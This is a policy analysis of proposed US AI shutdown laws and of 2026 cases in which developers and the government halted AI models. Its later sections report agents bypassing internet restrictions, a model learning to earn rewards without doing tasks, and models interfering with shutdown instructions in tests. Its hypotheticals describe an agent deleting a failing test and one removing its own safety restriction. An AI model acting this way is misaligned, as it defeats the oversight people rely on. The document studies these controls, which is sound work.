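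Schruers's example came from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. That conflict is real but has little to do with frontier models. Only three of the states' AI laws impose the frontier duties at issue here, and they resemble one another. As Davis Wright Tremaine argues, developers will probably run one compliance programme for all three.

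The duties still impose some burden, because one incident could require separate reports to several states, each with its own form and deadline. More states may add their own requirements. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The industry's preferred remedy is preemption. As introduced, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the sponsors aim the clause at the three state laws already enacted. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing.

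Neither shutdown nor whistleblower protection is among the three areas, so a state could argue that it may still require a kill switch. That would leave developers with some of the patchwork of state laws they hoped to avoid. State whistleblower laws might also remain partly in force. But if the federal law displaced developers' duty to follow their own frameworks, an employee in California would have fewer violations to report.

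Preemption also harms the public if the federal law is weaker or arrives late. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The draft would freeze state laws for three years, which Fiefia calls "a lifetime in AI", and some 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

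The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the narrower FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. The bill gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If preemption began on the day of enactment, a developer could spend much of that year under neither state nor federal framework duties.

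Trahan's rewrite, which she summarised on 19 November, would turn the clause into a "federal floor" that leaves more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and that he is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a floor. In December 2025, though, he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard".

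A federal floor that states can exceed protects the public if the federal law is weak, but it doesn't give developers a single set of rules. It may also be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law requires a report on ten kinds of event within 15 days, and a state requires one within three days for only five of them. The state law is faster but covers fewer events, so a court might have to decide whether it is "more protective". Trahan had not released the bill text by the end of November, so it is still unknown how she would handle such cases.

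Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said at the December event that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to go further, and courts could resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. Developers would face more consistent rules, but they would have to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide.

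### China and the White House

Chinese developers selling outside the United States would have none of these duties. Opponents therefore argue that Chinese rivals gain time to catch up whenever an American company spends time on audits or a government order keeps its best model offline. If a Chinese company took the lead, the most capable models might face less public scrutiny than before.

The Trump administration has long favored light regulation. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft statement that federal regulation overrides some state AI laws when they conflict with it. EPIC replied that neither the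 president nor the commission can displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration has also opposed duties that would fall mainly on the largest companies. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill covered developers of models above 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The bill died in the state Senate. A wish to spare small firms can't explain the administration's opposition, though the bill's child-safety rules for chatbots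 may have contributed to it.

Bullock describes a marked shift in tone among Trump administration officials after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Mollenkamp reports for CQ-Roll Call that Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models a few days before the June draft appeared. Those reviews are voluntary, so they do little to address the supporters' complaint that companies can withdraw their promises.

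Republican supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that the country can have safety without giving up its lead. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites", said Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. She argued that the United States needs both in order to stay ahead of its adversaries.

The competition argument is stronger against some duties than others. Companies file incident reports after an event, so the reports need not delay a release, and a shutdown control takes little time while nobody uses it. But an emergency order could take a company's best model off the market for weeks. The FRONTIER Act would also apply to a Chinese company that trained a frontier model and sold it to Americans, although American officials would struggle to enforce the law in China.

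The administration's chip policy makes the argument harder to accept from the White House. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would probably have helped Chinese developers far more than a duty to report incidents would slow American ones.

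## What the shutdown provisions require and who may give the order

A shutdown law must specify what a company has to be able to turn off and who can force it to do so. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, described the required shutdown capability in detail but left the decision to use it mostly with the developer. Two of the federal bills of 2026 would let an official order a shutdown, but they differ widely on what that official would have to show.

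### SB 1047's full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed, required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled. Derivatives included lightly modified versions and copies combined with other software.

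The developer needed this ability before it began the first training run. A model can do damage during training, for instance if the developer lets it use the internet to practise a task.

The duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not those that strangers had downloaded or stolen. The bill never defined "controlled", so it is unclear whether a copy on a business partner's servers would have counted. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with its own shutdown duty. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, neither company would have had to be able to turn the modified copy off.

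SB 1047 would have partly filled this gap by also requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. A cluster counted as large if its theoretical peak was at least 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in under 12 days. But the duty covered only customers using enough computing to train a covered model, so it would probably not have applied to a thief running a stolen copy on a modest number of rented chips.

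No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The developer had to state in its safety protocol when it would shut a model down, and had to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure when doing so. If the Attorney General thought a developer was leaving a dangerous model running, he or she would have had to sue. The bill prohibited developers from offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and a judge could have enforced that ban with an injunction. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

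Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, briefly contained a much weaker version of the duty. According to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, amendments to a 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. A developer could have complied by disclosing that it could not.

### The controls in the AI Kill Switch Act

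The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the duty at the federal level, but not immediately. The U.S. House text gives the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules that would bind companies. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, which would also update the bill's definitions each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

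The rules must require four capabilities. The differences between them matter most for AI agents, which keep working without a person typing each instruction.

- **Ending user access** stops customers from giving the system new tasks. An agent that already has a task could keep working on it.
- **Stopping inference** halts the computation that produces the model's output, so the agent stops too.
- **Suspending an account, user or pattern of use** leaves everyone else's service running. Either the company or the Secretary may identify the target, as a risk for a covered incident or for a breach of the law or of the company's terms of service.
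- **Shutting down the technology** presumably goes further than stopping inference and takes down the surrounding software as well, but the bill has no definition.

A company with only these controls might have to choose between doing very little and cutting off every customer. The Secretary must therefore consider requiring a graduated set of measures for use when there is credible evidence that a covered incident might happen. The company could slow the system down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or switch dependent services to a backup. For instance, if an agent began sending unauthorised emails, the company could disable email and leave the rest of the product working.

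The Secretary must consider these measures but doesn't have to adopt them, so the final rules could contain only the four basic controls. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. That could be up to three months after the binding rules were due, so companies might have to build the controls before seeing the government's advice.

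### What counts as a covered incident

Homeland Security could give an order only after a "covered incident", but the bill defines the term so broadly that this may not be much of a limit. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. In that one, a system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The others are:

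- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The sabotage clause doesn't specify who must have blocked the shutdown, so it could cover an employee or a hacker as well as the model. The bill's examples of loss of control are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting its monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. None of this counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions) or other structured testing.

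The bill's wording could cover events much smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix software that is failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, a passing result rather than working software. Supporters and reporters tend to describe a narrower power. Tom's Hardware wrote that the department could act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks".

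A court might well decide that Congress meant something more serious, given the examples in the definition. But the examples follow "including", so they do not limit the definition. The annual updates would not solve this, because they cover only which companies and systems fall under the law. Congress would have to narrow the definition of an incident.

### From the order to the appeal

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. A well-founded fear that one is about to occur is not enough. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it can include any of the four basic controls.

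The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did). It must also tell operators and users how the order may affect them, as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary. Because the company must keep the weights, it could restart the model later, and a thief could still steal it.

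After receiving the order, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, so the model could be offline for a week before the company hears anything. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the petition fails automatically.

The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. But the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no standard of evidence for the order, and no date on which the order expires. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for that report either.

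A company that ignored the order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the controls, carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. If a system earned $500 million a year, the minimum for coverage, ignoring the order for 25 days could cost the company as much as the system earns in a year. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the bill would also make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the House text penalises violations of the act and creates no liability for such harm.

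### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce and sets a much higher threshold. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, the danger must be one of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, though, the bill would let the Secretary act before any incident occurs.

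The bill is less clear about how soon the disaster must be than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the harm would be years away, as with a badly maintained dam. A Secretary who wanted to use the power aggressively could rely on that reading, and a developer would argue that it makes the word "imminent" meaningless.

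The order could apply to development and internal use as well as to deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers systems that a company makes available to others, and this is one of the largest differences between the two House bills. Commerce could stop a training run, or stop a developer's own engineers from using an unreleased model. It could also write a narrower order, such as one that allowed use only under specified security measures. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, so that a developer could not use a suspended model to train its successor.

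The process has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first, with a written explanation of why it could not wait. A final order requires written findings that set out the facts and the main reasons.

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until 15 April, unless a final order replaces it sooner. A final order lasts 90 days, which here would be until mid-July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

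At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. These requirements help the developer, but the hearing takes place within the Commerce Department and the bill doesn't define "adequate." If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them in a technical assessment before making its finding, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

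Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Congress must get a copy of each order within three days. The Secretary must also publish final orders, with redactions, but the bill doesn't require publication of provisional ones.

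The weak point is access to the courts. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review or pause a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A developer could lose its best model for 45 days and never get a court ruling on whether the evidence justified the order. The federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. That standard usually favours the government, so the burden of proof helps the developer much less in court than at the hearing.

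A violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act. Anyone who wilfully broke an order or directed others to break it could also go to prison for up to 10 years. An executive at a very rich company would probably worry more about prison than about the fine.

The FRONTIER Act has a better way of finding dangerous models than the AI Kill Switch Act, at least at the biggest companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess their safety measures continually. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. But the bill does not require developers to build shutdown controls in advance, so Commerce could order a shutdown that a company had never practised.

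### Kennedy's company-held switch

Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would apply to anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States. The government would have no role in deciding when to use the kill switch, and A News reports that the companies would make that decision. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch", Kennedy said, according to FOX 13 Seattle.

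The bill was unlikely to pass even before Senator Paul blocked it. Stanciuc (2026) reported the day before, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators expected none of the chamber's AI bills to move.

Kennedy's reason for wanting a switch conflicts with his choice of who should hold it. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves until, in the worst case, people can no longer control them. A company in the middle of that process might have the most valuable technology in the world and a rival close behind, which would give it as strong a reason to keep going as it is ever likely to have.

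### One event under three bills

Suppose a large developer sells an AI agent that repairs business software. A safety restriction prevents the agent from changing a customer's live database without approval. One night, while fixing a fault, the agent edits its own settings to remove the restriction and finishes the repair. The customer's database works, nobody is hurt, and an engineer at the developer finds the change in the logs the next morning.

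Homeland Security could probably act under the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill lists changing safety restrictions without authorisation as an example of loss of control, and it does not require any injury or loss. The developer's lawyers would have one decent argument, that the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given but chose a forbidden way to reach it. I would expect them to lose because the bill's example fits the event so closely.

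The order would still have to be proportionate. A full shutdown would be hard to justify over one harmless change, but the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the agent's use on live databases. Since the bill sets no expiry date for such orders, the restriction could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same event would probably not justify a shutdown order. Commerce would have to find a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe, and an unauthorised database repair falls far short of that. The event could still serve as evidence if the same model also helped to run power stations. The Secretary might argue that a model that had removed one restriction could remove others where the consequences would be far worse. A provisional order could then last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time.

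Under Kennedy's bill, only the developer could turn the agent off. It could do so for any length of time, or leave the agent running if it decided that the repair had gone well.

| Bill | Who could act | Finding required | How long an order could last | Earliest challenge in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred, which this event probably satisfies | No limit stated | Immediately |
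| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, which this event alone probably doesn't satisfy | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | None; the company decides | No government order | No government order to challenge |

If the agent instead removes the restriction during a structured test before release, the AI Kill Switch Act would exclude the event, however serious. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act on what the test revealed if the risk was grave enough. Each bill covers some cases that the other does not.

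### Who should hold the switch

The House bills would leave companies free to stop their own models at any time. The dispute is over whether officials should be able to stop a model when the company refuses. Kennedy would let the company's refusal stand. Representative Lieu thinks the government needs "clear authority and process" for that situation, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

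Companies can act faster than the government. An engineer on duty can cut off a misbehaving agent without consulting the government, while Homeland Security would first have to learn of the incident and consult two other officials. The department might wait up to 15 days for the company's report alone. For an attack that unfolds in hours, the company is the only realistic first responder. This speed is a good reason to require companies to have a switch and to let their engineers use it, but it matters little when a company has decided to leave a model running for weeks.

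Companies also know more about their own systems than officials do, because they have the logs and the people who trained the model. An official who acts on a partial account might shut down something harmless. But the government may know things that a single developer doesn't. For example, it may know that a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights, or that similar agents at two other companies have just failed in the same way. Homeland Security could also subpoena a company's records. So the knowledge gap is a better reason to make officials review the company's evidence than to deny them any power.

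The main argument for letting the government order a shutdown is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer that turns off its best model loses revenue immediately and may lose customers permanently, while much of the harm from leaving it on could fall on people outside the company. Developers have sometimes paused their own work despite this conflict. It is most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, because managers can then persuade themselves that the problem is just a bug. An order that applied to every affected company would also reduce the fear of losing ground to competitors by being cautious.

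Officials may also have their own interests, such as protecting an agency that relies on a model, helping a company they favour or punishing one whose executives have criticised the president. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which makes the act a poor check on dangerous uses by the state. In June the Commerce Department temporarily removed Anthropic's models from the market, which shows that an administration can already do this without a shutdown law. The removal doesn't show that the motive was political, but it makes the worry about abuse more than theoretical.

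The AI Kill Switch Act is the easier of the two House bills to abuse. A hostile Secretary could wait for a minor covered incident, which a widely used agent might produce quite often, and then impose a restriction with no end date. An official could also try to use the power to suspend individual users against a newspaper or campaign group that relies on the model. The proportionality requirement and the right to go to court would make such orders risky for the government. But the bill doesn't require the department to publish its orders, and public-records laws wouldn't cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might find it hard to tell a safety measure from a political one.

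The FRONTIER Act has a stronger defence against political misuse. It would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any action that bypassed it. But an administration could cite espionage or trade policy instead and argue that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

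Both bills require a developer to shut down its model before contesting the order. This is sensible if the danger is real, because a developer could otherwise keep a dangerous model running throughout an appeal. But if the danger is not real, the developer of a model that earns $500 million a year would lose about $62 million in revenue over a 45-day shutdown, and neither bill offers compensation for a mistaken order.

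Under SB 1047, a judge would have had to approve a shutdown before the state could force one. That is harder to abuse than an order from a cabinet secretary, but probably too slow when a model is already causing damage. A better compromise might require stronger evidence for more severe measures. An official could disable one capability for a few days after a minor incident, but would need written findings and early court review to keep a whole model offline for months. The AI Kill Switch Act has the graduated measures this would need, and the FRONTIER Act has the expiry dates and the burden of proof.

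Congress can't get that result just by passing both bills. Section 8 would prevent officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If both bills passed, Homeland Security could probably still respond to the harmless change in the repair agent's settings, but it might have no power to act once the agent threatened thousands of lives. Only Commerce could act then, and no rule would guarantee that Homeland Security told Commerce what it knew.

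## Whether a shutdown would work when it is needed

Turning off an AI system can mean stopping one agent, closing an account, ending all service of a model, halting a training run, or recalling a model's weights. A developer can do the first four fairly quickly on computers it controls, but it can't recall weights once outsiders have a copy. Developers stopped several of their own systems in 2026, and those cases are the best available evidence of how well a shutdown works. None of the published accounts describes a model that resisted being stopped, so the cases mostly show how well companies carry out a shutdown.

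### What a developer can and can't turn off

| What stops | What the developer controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The computation behind the agent's next step, and the tools it can use | Messages, files and programs the agent has already left elsewhere |
| An account | The customer's login and access keys | The customer's access through another company's product |
| All service of a model | Its own apps and its API, the connection that other software uses | Cloud partners that sell the same model, unless they cooperate |
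| A training run | The machines and the saved versions of the model | Anything the model did outside before the halt |
| The weights | Copies on its own machines | Published or stolen copies |

A single agent is technically simple to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a small automated classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

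Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents found public information held by the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Turning those agents off would leave the posts online. If an agent had started a program on a rented server, the program would keep running after the agent was turned off. If that program relied on another company's model, the agent's developer couldn't cut off its access to the model.

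Closing an account works well against one malicious customer, provided the developer can identify them. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. But a software company may serve thousands of people through a single account. The developer then has to cut off all of them or rely on the software company to identify the malicious user.

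A developer that halts a training run can also go back to an earlier saved version. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. Resuming from an older version removed the habit, whereas a halt alone would only have stopped it from getting worse.

Developers can reliably control an open-weight model only before they release it. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, OpenAI postponed a model for extra safety tests because it could not retract the weights afterwards. If someone steals unpublished weights, the developer can at least ask cloud companies to look for the model.

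In tests, models have interfered with shutdown instructions, so a developer also needs controls that work from outside the model, such as a way to cut off the machines it runs on.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both models were offline three days later.

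Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials it had found a way around the safeguards. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Both models stayed up after the call.

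The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., less than five hours later. Anthropic's executives were still talking to officials for part of that time, so the technical work may have been much quicker. About a day had passed since Amazon's warning, and most of it was spent deciding whether to shut the model down.

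The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from one of its models. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* cites reports that tied the order to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the model off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

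Anthropic said the suspended model had been available to hundreds of millions of people. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government on 23 June and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion also planned to ask for an injunction, which normally requires showing irreparable harm, so it had a legal reason to describe the harm that way. Few hospitals or banks could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would probably be much more disruptive.

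The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company would restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", so even a planned restart didn't happen everywhere at once.

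It is unclear whether the suspension made anyone safer. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. All of those models stayed online. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw the report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

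A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and pausing access itself. In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya also criticises Anthropic for promoting its new models as exceptionally dangerous and then arguing that what the bypass revealed was widely available, though the firm accepts that both claims may be partly true. If Anthropic's own tests are right, however, the suspension removed very little danger.

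Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, but that is much less disruptive than losing the whole model. A developer cannot prepare such a fix for a flaw that nobody has found, so it may still need to turn a model off while it builds one.

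### Pauses inside the companies

The pauses in training and testing involved no negotiation with the government, so they should show how fast a company can act on its own judgment. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed one of these pauses. The company had let some staff use a model built for long-running tasks, found new kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and paused access.

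OpenAI's first large pause followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company acted "immediately" but does not give the hour of the discovery or the halt. OpenAI stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

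Condon puts the start of this pause in July, though OpenAI announced it on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI announced no interruption for its customers. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI then set a target for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

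On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

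This case is the most informative. OpenAI owned the machines, its monitoring had raised an alert, and it had just rewritten its procedures. But the automatic stop had failed and nobody was sure who should act, so the agent didn't have to resist a shutdown.

OpenAI stopped only that run at first. On 25 September it announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models or use without tools. OpenAI said it would restart after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more security testing, and it permanently abandoned the affected model. The wider pause came five days after the incident, so it was a considered decision about risk and is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle an emergency.

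Anthropic's pause was narrower. After three incidents disclosed on 30 July, it stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

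Anthropic doesn't say how long it took to halt the work after discovering the incidents. But a faster switch wouldn't solve another problem in its account, which is that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use.

None of these pauses took a released product away from customers. The companies lost time and research, but the pauses don't show that a developer would voluntarily turn off the model that earns most of its money.

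Satya Nadella endorses human-controlled switches, while Bill Gates prefers automated monitoring and thinks that relying on a manual switch misunderstands complex software, according to FOX 13 Seattle. OpenAI needed both in September. Monitoring showed that a run had to be stopped, and people had to stop it manually when the automatic control failed.

### Hospitals, banks and other dependent users

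A sudden shutdown can itself cause harm. If a developer shuts down an agent that a bank uses to move money between customers' accounts, some money may have left one account without reaching the other, and the bank would have to find every half-finished transfer. A hospital that uses the same model to summarise patients' records would have to go back to reading them in full, perhaps with fewer staff than it had before it bought the software.

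These customers already exist. Anthropic has announced a partnership with DXC Technology, an IT services company, to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Another partner, Tata Consultancy Services, plans to build Claude-based products for clients in finance and healthcare.

Stopping even individual agents can affect the users who depend on them. OpenAI's newest monitoring can pause a task that looks unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API, which most business software uses, stops. OpenAI warns that the monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by long-running agents.

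The obvious remedy is to fall back to an earlier model, as Fable 5 does when it passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8. To do this for a whole hospital, several things have to be true:

- The earlier model must still be in service, and it must not share the flaw. Mythos 5 would have been useless as a backup for Fable 5, because the two are the same model underneath.
- The hospital's software must be able to send its requests to the other model and make sense of the replies.
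- Someone must have checked beforehand that the earlier model does the job well enough, and that the hospital's contracts and data rules allow its use.
- The backup must have enough computing power. A developer can reuse the machines of the model it has turned off, but a rival can't. If three companies share customers equally and one stops, each of the others needs 50% more capacity.

Lawyers who advise business users concentrate on this kind of preparation. After the Fable 5 order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to find all software that might call the suspended models, including software that switches to the latest model automatically, and to check whether a supplier was still sending requests to those models through another platform. The firm also warned against switching to a substitute without reviewing it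 first, which is sensible but hard to do in the five hours before a model becomes unavailable.

Mishcon de Reya notes that most AI providers' contracts let them suspend service to comply with regulations, so customers may get little compensation for a shutdown. It expects regulators to ask banks, hospitals and infrastructure companies about their dependence on a single foreign provider. Steptoe advises firms not to rely on one model for anything critical. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a second system that can take over immediately. A backup costs money every month and is useful only in an emergency, so many companies will be tempted to skip it.

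Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says some customers are also asking their AI suppliers for kill-switch rights in contracts, so that they can stop an agent themselves. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she explains that they can't just turn the model off because it no longer runs on their premises. She suggests that companies decide in advance when to slow a system down and when to stop it. For example, a bank could block its agent from making payments but still let it answer questions.

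A developer could also keep hospitals connected while cutting off everyone else. This makes sense if the danger comes from a few malicious customers, but much less sense if the model itself is behaving dangerously, because the hospitals would be using the same model.

### What a drill or audit would have to show

An auditor who read OpenAI's procedures on 19 September would have found monitoring, an automatic stop and a time limit for the staff. The automatic stop failed the next day. Written procedures are therefore weak evidence that a shutdown works, and a developer would have to show that it works on running systems.

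The drill should come without warning, preferably at night, and in some rounds the organisers should disable the automatic stop so that people have to act. They should time the drill from the first alert to the model's last output, including any argument over who has the authority. If a developer claims it can end all service of a model, testers should try to reach the model through every cloud partner and under every name it has. The developer should also show that it can cut off one group of users without cutting off everyone, which Anthropic couldn't do in June.

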